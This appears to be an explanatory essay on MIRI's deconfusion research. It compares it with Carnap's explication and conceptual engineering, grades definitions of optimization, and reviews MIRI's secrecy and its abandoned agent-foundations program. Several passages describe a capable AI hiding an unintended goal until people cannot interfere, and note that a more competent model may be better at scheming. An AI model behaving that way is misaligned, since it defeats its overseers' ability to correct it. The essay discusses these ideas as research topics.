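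The end product of deconfusion is a handle, an account of the confusing concept in clearer terms. It can be a formal definition, a list of examples or even a story. When people lack the basic concepts they need to build a handle, they have to build what Shimi calls a language. Examples include Cartesian frames and the vocabulary that Hubinger and colleagues introduced for learned optimization. A translation avoids that work by connecting the topic to a field people already understand. Shimi compares these tasks to programming. Building a handle is like writing a function nobody yet knows how to write, building a language is like designing better components for it, and finding a translation is like noticing that an existing library already provides it.

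Shimi grants that conceptual engineering is close to building handles, but gives four reasons for not using the name. The most substantial is that conceptual engineering doesn't include languages or translations. But the field does more than repair concepts one at a time. Chalmers's definition includes new concepts, and these may well be basic ones that people use to build others. Carnap's work on confirmation was also a translation in Shimi's sense, since it moved a muddled notion into probability theory. Shimi's objection is stronger for whole systems of concepts. Carnap never explained how to explicate a system, as Brun points out, whereas Cartesian frames define agents, environments, control and observation together.

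Shimi also thinks that "engineering" is the wrong word for some handles, such as stories about how an AI might go wrong. Chalmers does allow people to design a concept by giving paradigm cases, which is much like Shimi's list of examples. But a story about one disaster can clarify what someone is worried about without giving them a new concept, so deconfusion seems broader here.

The remaining reasons are about the label. Some alignment researchers already say "deconfusion", which is a good practical reason to keep the word, and Chalmers gives much the same reason for keeping "conceptual engineering". The other reason is that "conceptual engineering" comes with baggage because philosophers have written so much about it, whereas people who discuss deconfusion cite only MIRI's post. This is a poor reason, because the baggage includes objections that apply to deconfusion whatever people call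 it.

Shimi could have given a fifth reason. Shimi's account has no equivalent of implementation, the work of getting people to use a new concept, because a handle succeeds once it helps the researcher who needed it. In Soares's examples, the concepts also have to reach other people. Cantor's theory helped Soares only because it had spread, and better concepts of optimization will make AI safer only if the people building AI use them. MIRI made this adoption harder by deciding not to publish most of its later work.

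### Checking a handle

Shimi proposes checking whether a handle is accurate, meaning that it fits the intuitions people started with, and whether it is useful for the application. These checks closely match Carnap's criteria of similarity and fruitfulness. But Carnap measured fruitfulness by the general laws or theorems a concept helps people state, while Shimi can count a handle as useful even if it produces none. Shimi also doesn't separately require exactness, so a story can qualify as a handle. A language passes if people can use it to build the handles they wanted.

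Shimi claims that these checks make deconfusion easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research, which seems too strong. The intuitions that a handle has to fit are assumed to be confused, so we have to give up some of them, and checking for accuracy doesn't show which. For example, anyone who tests an account of confirmation against both principles about evidence will reject every consistent account. Checking for usefulness can show which intuitions to give up when the application is close at hand. But if the application is curiosity, almost anything interesting passes, and if it is controlling an AI that hasn't been built yet, nobody can run the test.

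### Discovery or design

Soares speaks of finding concepts that cut nature at its joints, as though the right ones already exist. Shimi looks for a version of a concept that helps with the application, not for the concept's essence. Carnap similarly thought that a vague concept has no single correct replacement, only better and worse ones for a given purpose.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Biologists decided that their concept of fish should support general laws, but they didn't decide which animals are similar enough for such laws to hold. Chalmers likewise holds that in philosophy that aims at truth, a concept matters because of the claims people can establish with it. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the logical induction criterion, then had to discover what followed from it. Even Shimi's ideal handle sounds like a discovery, since it is a formal definition with an argument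 that no other definition would work.

Deconfusion researchers and conceptual engineers disagree about how many concepts to expect. In the collection edited by Burgess and colleagues, Josh Dever imagines two astronomers arguing about whether Pluto is a planet. One astronomer divides such bodies into primary and dwarf planets, the other into solitary and belt planets. They soon agree that Pluto is both a dwarf planet and a solitary planet, and could combine their theories. Flint and Hubinger could do the same with the ball in the valley, because both can accept that it returns to the bottom and that it doesn't search for anything. Chalmers, who thinks most philosophical words have several useful concepts near them, would keep both definitions.

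Concluding that every application needs its own concept of optimization would be disappointing for MIRI, because its argument depends on concepts that still apply to AI far more powerful than today's. A concept that suits current neural networks may not suit the systems MIRI fears. However, not everyone in this tradition expects a single answer, and Demski denies that there is one true rationality.

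### Does a new concept change the subject?

In 1963 the British philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart.

One of Strawson's examples is the puzzle of whether an object that feels warm to one person and cold to another is really warm, really cold, or neither. If a physicist replaces "warm" with "temperature", the puzzle goes away, because a thermometer gives one reading however the object feels. But we still don't know what was wrong with the reasoning that puzzled us. Strawson thought that a philosopher has to explain where a paradox came from as well as get rid of it. A new concept that stays closer to the old one may help, but in his view the explanation of how the two are related then contributes more than the new concept does.

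Cantor's theory of infinity meets this standard because it shows where the argument for 8 = 0 goes wrong. Cartesian frames would not meet it if offered as a solution to the five-and-ten problem, because they assume the agent is free to choose.

Strawson's objection also applies to Flint's definition of an optimizing system, because it covers balls in valleys, which are not what people who worry about AI have in mind. The worry about takeover, as Jha and colleagues describe it, is that a very capable AI would pursue a goal its developers never intended, become better at pursuing it, and hide it until people could no longer interfere. A ball resembles such a system only in tending to end up in the same place when someone pushes it.

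Carnap replied to Strawson that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so it may be no loss if the original problem disappears. This reply is little help with AI, because an AI system would be dangerous or safe however people described it.

Brun's better reply is that whether a new concept changes the subject depends on what the concept is for. Botanists count bananas as berries but not strawberries, which is fine in botany but would be unhelpful in a kitchen. New concepts also often include extreme cases, as when physicists say that an object at rest has a velocity of zero. The ball may be such a case. Resistance to interference is a large part of what people fear about AI, and a definition of it can harmlessly include balls. But people can't use that definition to identify dangerous systems unless they add further conditions.

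Cappelen argues that people can keep talking about the same thing even when the meaning of a word shifts. If two people say that Jill is smart, we can report that they said the same thing, even if their standards for "smart" differ a little. Similarly, someone who uses Yudkowsky's definition and someone who uses Flint's can agree that a chess program is an optimizer. The meanings must be fairly close, though. Two researchers who say that a change has made a model better aligned don't agree if one means that it invents fewer facts and the other means that it is less likely to seize power. According to Jha and colleagues, the same change could please one and alarm the other, because a more competent model may also be better at scheming.

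Chalmers suggests using a new word and admitting that the subject has changed. Flint partly does this by saying "optimizing system". Jha and colleagues recommend the same approach for alignment, using terms such as "preference alignment" for research on whether current models have desirable preferences. This approach seems safest because it makes it harder to slide from "this AI is an optimizing system", which could also be said of a ball, to "this AI has a goal and will hide it".

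### Two definitions graded by Carnap's criteria

The grades below are this report's own, based on Carnap's criteria. They assume the purpose is to find out whether a trained neural network might pursue a goal its developers didn't intend.

| Criterion | Flint's optimizing system | Hubinger and colleagues' internal search |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Fair: it keeps resistance to disturbance, but adds balls and trees | Fair: it fits programs that plan, but excludes a network that plays chess equally well without searching |
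| Exactness | Fair: it sets no threshold for a "small" target, and the answer depends on which variables one counts | Poor: it is often unclear what counts as search, or as an explicitly represented objective, inside a network |
| Fruitfulness | Fair: it allows comparisons between very different systems, but says little about a network's internals | Good: it lets people ask when training produces a search for the wrong objective |
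| Simplicity | Good: it needs no division into optimizer and optimized | Fair: it needs a set of options, a search and an objective |

Internal search comes out slightly ahead if fruitfulness counts most, as many readers of Carnap think it should. But it grades poorly on exactness, which developers would need to check a real network. The ranking could also change with the purpose. Flint's definition would work better for judging whether a company and its AI systems were together becoming hard to stop, because it doesn't require finding the part that does the optimizing.

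### Deconfusion and formalization

MIRI's best-known results are mathematical, and Luke Muehlhauser, Soares's predecessor as director, seemed to suggest that a confusion is resolved only once someone has written down the mathematics. In his post "From Philosophy to Math to Engineering", he argued that safe AI should follow the same path as the study of causality, which began in philosophy, became mathematics in Judea Pearl's work, and then became usable by engineers.

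In another 2021 post, *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, Shimi objected that deconfusion matters, not formalization. Almost anyone with practice can produce a formal definition, and the hard part is showing that it captures the concept. Formal work also looks more serious than the intuitions behind it, so people can forget that they wanted to understand the intuitions. Shimi had met newcomers who believed they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute at all.

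Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Muehlhauser never meant that all of philosophy should become mathematics, and that Pearl had achieved deconfusion about causality rather than "merely formalizing" it. He wrote that MIRI's researchers had been trying to sketch how to align an AGI when they ran into basic problems about self-reference. Shimi answered that even Pearl's work may not be final, since Garrabrant's later theory of finite factored sets casts doubt on some of its assumptions. So the two largely agreed about the aim, and Bensinger accepted that "deconfusion" was the clearer name for what Pearl had done.

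Philosophers have had the same argument about Carnap. Strawson, like many later readers, took explication to mean building a formal system. Brun shows that Carnap explicitly denied this, and the fish example contains no formal logic. Brun goes further than Carnap by arguing that a new concept needn't be less vague than the old one, as long as it isn't vaguer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap thought a concept needs explication only when it is not clear enough for the purpose at hand.

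By that standard, how much mathematics alignment needs depends on MIRI's premise that aiming a stronger AI requires more precise concepts. If the premise is true, stories and lists of examples can help people see a danger, but developers will need far more exact concepts to avoid it.

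## Whether the work has made progress

There is no agreed measure of confusion, so it is hard to show that research has reduced it. Soares admitted in a 2018 post that, for the moment, people would have to judge deconfusion mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible. He added in a footnote that the answer to a resolved confusion usually sounds obvious, so it doesn't look like much of a result. In the same post, MIRI announced that it would stop publishing most of its research.

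### The decision not to publish

MIRI would now keep results internal by default and release one only if it expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares feared that some of its ideas might help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which ones. If MIRI's insights were like interval arithmetic, it should spread them widely. Interval arithmetic computes with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, which keeps rounding errors within known limits but makes nothing run faster. Insights like probability theory, however, could speed up AI as well as make it safer. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a picture by itself, but researchers relied on it to discover the methods that can.

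Researchers said the worry also made them flinch from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew nothing would get out. Soares also doubted that outsiders would get much from half-formed ideas, just as most practical scientists got little from Faraday's notebooks, and he thought explaining them would slow down a small team in a hurry. But he expected MIRI to lose feedback from other scientists, and donations from people who couldn't see whether the work deserved support.

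Outsiders had been able to check the work before. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess papers by MIRI's researchers. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, reports that four were Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers and eight were outside experts. He called the results very valuable, though they were not flattering. Dewey (2017), then head of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety program, recalls in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* that he concluded from the reviews that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Open Philanthropy called this conclusion "particularly tentative". After 2018, outsiders could not repeat the exercise for most of MIRI's new research.

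At least one MIRI researcher came to think that secrecy had slowed the work. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) blames the loss of feedback, and recalls a general idea at MIRI that if the team came up with something good enough, something would happen, though it was never clear what. Soares's comparison with Faraday is also less reassuring than he made it sound, because Faraday's experiments could prove him wrong whether or not anyone read his notebooks. MIRI had theorems and some software, but much less that could show it had chosen the wrong concept.

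### Four claims for agent foundations

People who argue about this research are often defending or attacking different claims. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four of these claims.

| Claim | What the research would provide | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful understanding | Wei Dai, on decision theory |
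| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, which may stay imprecise | Soares, Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Demski |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced AI that people understand | Demski, who thinks it possible |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any advanced AI will do | John Wentworth |

Incidental utility is the easiest claim to defend because it doesn't depend on this research mattering more than any other. The other three claims, in their full form, include the further claim that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without this research. Even incidental utility has a critic in Dai, who thinks such research could do net harm by advancing AI capabilities and gave this as a reason for giving up decision theory.

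Rice and Manheim use logical quantifiers to explain the difference between precise specification and prediction. Let P(x) mean "we can understand and predict how AI system x will act". Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true for some x, whereas prediction needs one that makes it true for every x. This matters because understanding a single design well is no help if developers build something else. Wentworth compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. Statistical mechanics adds nothing to quantum mechanics in principle, but in practice physicists could predict little of interest without it.

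The paper grew out of Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (2020), which combines the claims into one condition. Agent foundations deserves top priority if work on making machine learning safe is unpromising and at least one of the following is true:

- Even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align AI.
- A precise theory exists, and it helps to align AI.
- A theory can predict the behavior of any agent.

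A critic can therefore win by showing that machine learning safety is promising. Otherwise, the critic has to refute all three. Showing that no precise theory exists is not enough. Rice wrote the post because it wasn't clear what people disagreed about, which is one of Shimi's signs of confusion.

### Can an imprecise theory reach far enough?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that it would be enough to make concepts clearer without making them precise. Engineers build complicated things in layers, and this works only if they can mostly ignore the layers below. Someone who writes x + y in the programming language Python can rely on getting the sum, but in C, an older language, they have to remember that a number too large for its storage space will come out wrong. Logic gates are reliable enough that people have built search engines many layers above them. A less precise theory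 supports only conclusions close to it, as when evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. MIRI's research has to get from ideal agents to machine learning, and from there to AGI. Shah is more hopeful about imprecise concepts that apply directly to machine learning, because they skip the first of these steps.

Demski replied that biologists have built further theories on reproductive fitness, including kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. Demski also said that computer security experts don't usually need an exact model of an attacker, and instead look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah answered that those assumptions have to be about the system people actually build, and that an imprecise theory of rationality can't make anyone confident of them. The two agreed that their dispute depended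 on whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough to build on, but they didn't settle it.

One response to Rice's post improves on the idea of precision by arguing that every simplification loses something, and that a precise theory is better because people can work out how much. On this view, economists are better off with their unrealistic model of rational agents because they can partly estimate how wrong it is. Logical induction does poorly by this standard because people can't use its long-run guarantees to work out how far off its prices are on a given day.

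Shah's objection seems right if such a theory is used to certify that a particular system is safe. It is weaker if the theory only has to alert people to a problem they would have missed, because they can then study that problem in real systems.

### Is good reasoning too messy for a theory?

Paul Christiano, who later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, suspects that good reasoning is as messy as biology. Jessica Taylor, who summarized his disagreement with MIRI, adds that attempts to formalize human thinking have not always led to the most capable AI. The success of deep learning suggests that letting a system learn to reason usually works better.

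A participant in a later debate suggested that an elegant theory may describe only mediocre reasoners if reasoning is like multiplying matrices, here meaning square tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. Faster methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4 steps, and they get more complicated as they get faster. Another participant replied that the simple method is good enough for anyone who just needs the number of steps not to grow too quickly.

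A defender of MIRI's approach compared intelligence to flight. A full account of how a bird flies is enormously complicated, but engineers can build aircraft that are faster than birds and easier to understand. This is a good answer if developers are willing to build AI systems that are easier to understand, but the leading systems are trained neural networks, which correspond to the birds. The comparison therefore supports precise specification much better than it supports prediction.

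Christiano's disagreement with MIRI was also narrower than it can sound. Taylor reports that Christiano mostly agreed that simple rules of reasoning let people draw sound conclusions about distant galaxies, even conclusions they can never check directly. He favored foundational research on how an aligned AI could acquire such rules.

### Realism about rationality

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought that hopes for a precise theory rested on an assumption he called "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, dates the phrase to September 2018. A realist about rationality thinks intelligence is more like momentum, which physicists can define with an equation. Ngo thought it was more like an organism's evolutionary fitness, which biologists can't define that way because it depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and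 its surroundings. He traced much of his skepticism about agent foundations to this view.

Demski replied that there is no true rationality, decision theory, or even notion of intelligence out in the world. Demski worked on agent foundations because confusion remained even after accepting this, and because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless while people were still so confused. If Demski is right, Ngo's argument counts against precise specification and prediction but not against deconfusion. Biologists likewise needed the concept of fitness even though no equation gives its value.

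By 2020 Ngo preferred to reframe the disagreement as being about how much we can learn from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence about the AI systems people worry about. This is a better question because the answer can be "something, but not much", and because a theory of that limiting case already exists.

### What AIXI has done for real systems

Dewey had found no case in which anyone used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The obvious candidates were AIXI, the ideal agent that gives simpler worlds more weight, and Solomonoff induction, the prediction method it relies on. Someone might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and still learn nothing about how the network could fail.

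Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's research would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research, and about 10% after allowing for the alternatives. Dewey thought the most promising alternative was to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Dewey also credited MIRI with doing a kind of basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had said that AIXI inspired their work. But Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case for the research, and found none of the results very persuasive.

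Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI both as a contrast and as a model of success. They feel that they really understand how Alexei, the agent outside the game, works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well. On this view, AIXI can be a success even if nobody applies it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that the main benefit would come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were unsolved, and that the complicated parts of a solution would not carry over to real AI. This is a fair answer to Dewey, but it means giving up the most visible sign of progress, the use of this kind of theory in real systems, which Dewey had said was most likely to change his mind.

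Dewey also counted it against the research that few AI researchers championed it, though he offered a counterexample. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers championed it. But he knew philosophers who had studied that work seriously and thought well of it, while the expert advisers he trusted on AI were unimpressed by the rest of the research.

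### Other ways to become less confused

Someone can accept everything Soares says about confusion and still prefer different research. Ngo argued that machine learning safety research removes confusion too. A commenter on Rice's post, evidently Ngo, asks for more cognitive science and less mathematics and logic. The commenter is very excited about deconfusion, but doesn't expect precise technical research to be the way to reach an imprecise theory.

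As Rice presents MIRI's side, the rival approaches don't break thinking down into small enough parts. Another commenter defended the research on the ground that others neglect it. On this view, the best questions to work on now are the smallest set that, added to what mainstream researchers will have done by the time someone builds AGI, would let people align it. This is a sensible way to choose questions, but it doesn't show that questions about ideal agents are in that set.

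The work on learned optimization by Hubinger and colleagues supports Ngo, because it removed some confusion by starting from how people train networks.

### MIRI's record from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI could resolve enough confusion before anyone built AGI. Much of that hope rested on the 2017 research directions, which sought a new basis for optimization to replace gradient descent. By December 2019 MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares said the project had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020). Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because it was moving too slowly.

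Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Bad execution would leave the argument for deconfusion mostly intact, but a flawed theory would be evidence that MIRI's researchers could misjudge which ideas were promising. Outsiders couldn't find out which it was because MIRI had kept the work private.

A MIRI staff member clarified that MIRI was scaling back only the 2017 directions and was still working on embedded agency, after some readers took the announcement to mean that it was giving up on agent foundations. MIRI considered Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public work of 2020. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when, as with Emmy, the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider.

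In 2023 MIRI turned toward policy and public communication, explaining that researchers, including its own, had made little progress on alignment compared with what was needed. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes its plan to persuade policymakers and the public that frontier AI development must be shut down. In the same issue, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. AI had advanced quickly, and Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI still called some of the team's work "stellar", and had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided to part ways.

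Soares's argument depended on better concepts arriving before AGI. By 2024, MIRI's leaders, who had made that argument, had concluded that the research would probably not give developers what they needed in time. This doesn't mean that the concepts were bad.

In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien gave a personal assessment, calling the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and crediting it with ideas that became foundational to discussions of agency. Sabien also said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI dates the start of its failed program to 2017 and was already scaling it back in 2020, but Sabien probably means the same program, since some staff were still trying to rescue it when MIRI announced the failure.

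Sabien was answering someone who had asked which projects were successes and how MIRI could tell. The reply describes how the projects felt to one staff member but gives no test an outsider could apply. Soares's 2018 question of how to recognize deconfusion still had no better answer.

### What became of the concepts

Learned optimization is the clearest example of how a new concept can change what people ask about practical AI. By 2020 Hubinger was working at MIRI and, according to MIRI, had compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. For each proposal, he considered whether the training objective was a good one (outer alignment) and whether the trained system would pursue it (inner alignment). The proposals relied on machine learning, so the distinction had become a practical checklist for judging other people's plans. Hubinger also had to publish a clarification of the terms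 that year, a year after the original paper, so people were evidently using them, but not always in the same way.

Research on embedded agency continued outside MIRI. Demski went on studying "tiling agents", agents that keep certain properties when they can modify themselves. The main difficulty is trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself, whose actions one can't predict in detail. Demski wants to know when an AI system will preserve whatever makes it safe, and when people can justifiably trust it. This continues the work on robust delegation. Demski still thought that confusion about concepts such as human values was the bottleneck in AI safety, but planned to work more openly by publishing more and holding research calls that anyone could join.

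Researchers elsewhere also took up infra-Bayesianism. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that one of them had used it to interpret quantum physics, and that participants in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, were extending it to bargaining. These uses suggest that the theory is fruitful in Carnap's sense, though quantum physics is not closely related to aligning AI.

AI may eventually do some of this research. One commenter on MIRI's newsletter had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, so that its research would be ready if AI became able to help with it. After talking with the team, the commenter decided the team would be better off in an organization that believed in the work. Demski also wanted to use AI to speed up safety research.

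Help from AI systems would be easiest to trust where people can check the answer. An AI system could prove that a new procedure meets the logical induction criterion, and a computer could verify the proof. It is much harder to check whether the criterion captures what we mean by reasonable uncertainty. And if the concept is "aligned", people would be relying on an AI system's definition of the word when deciding whether to trust that system.
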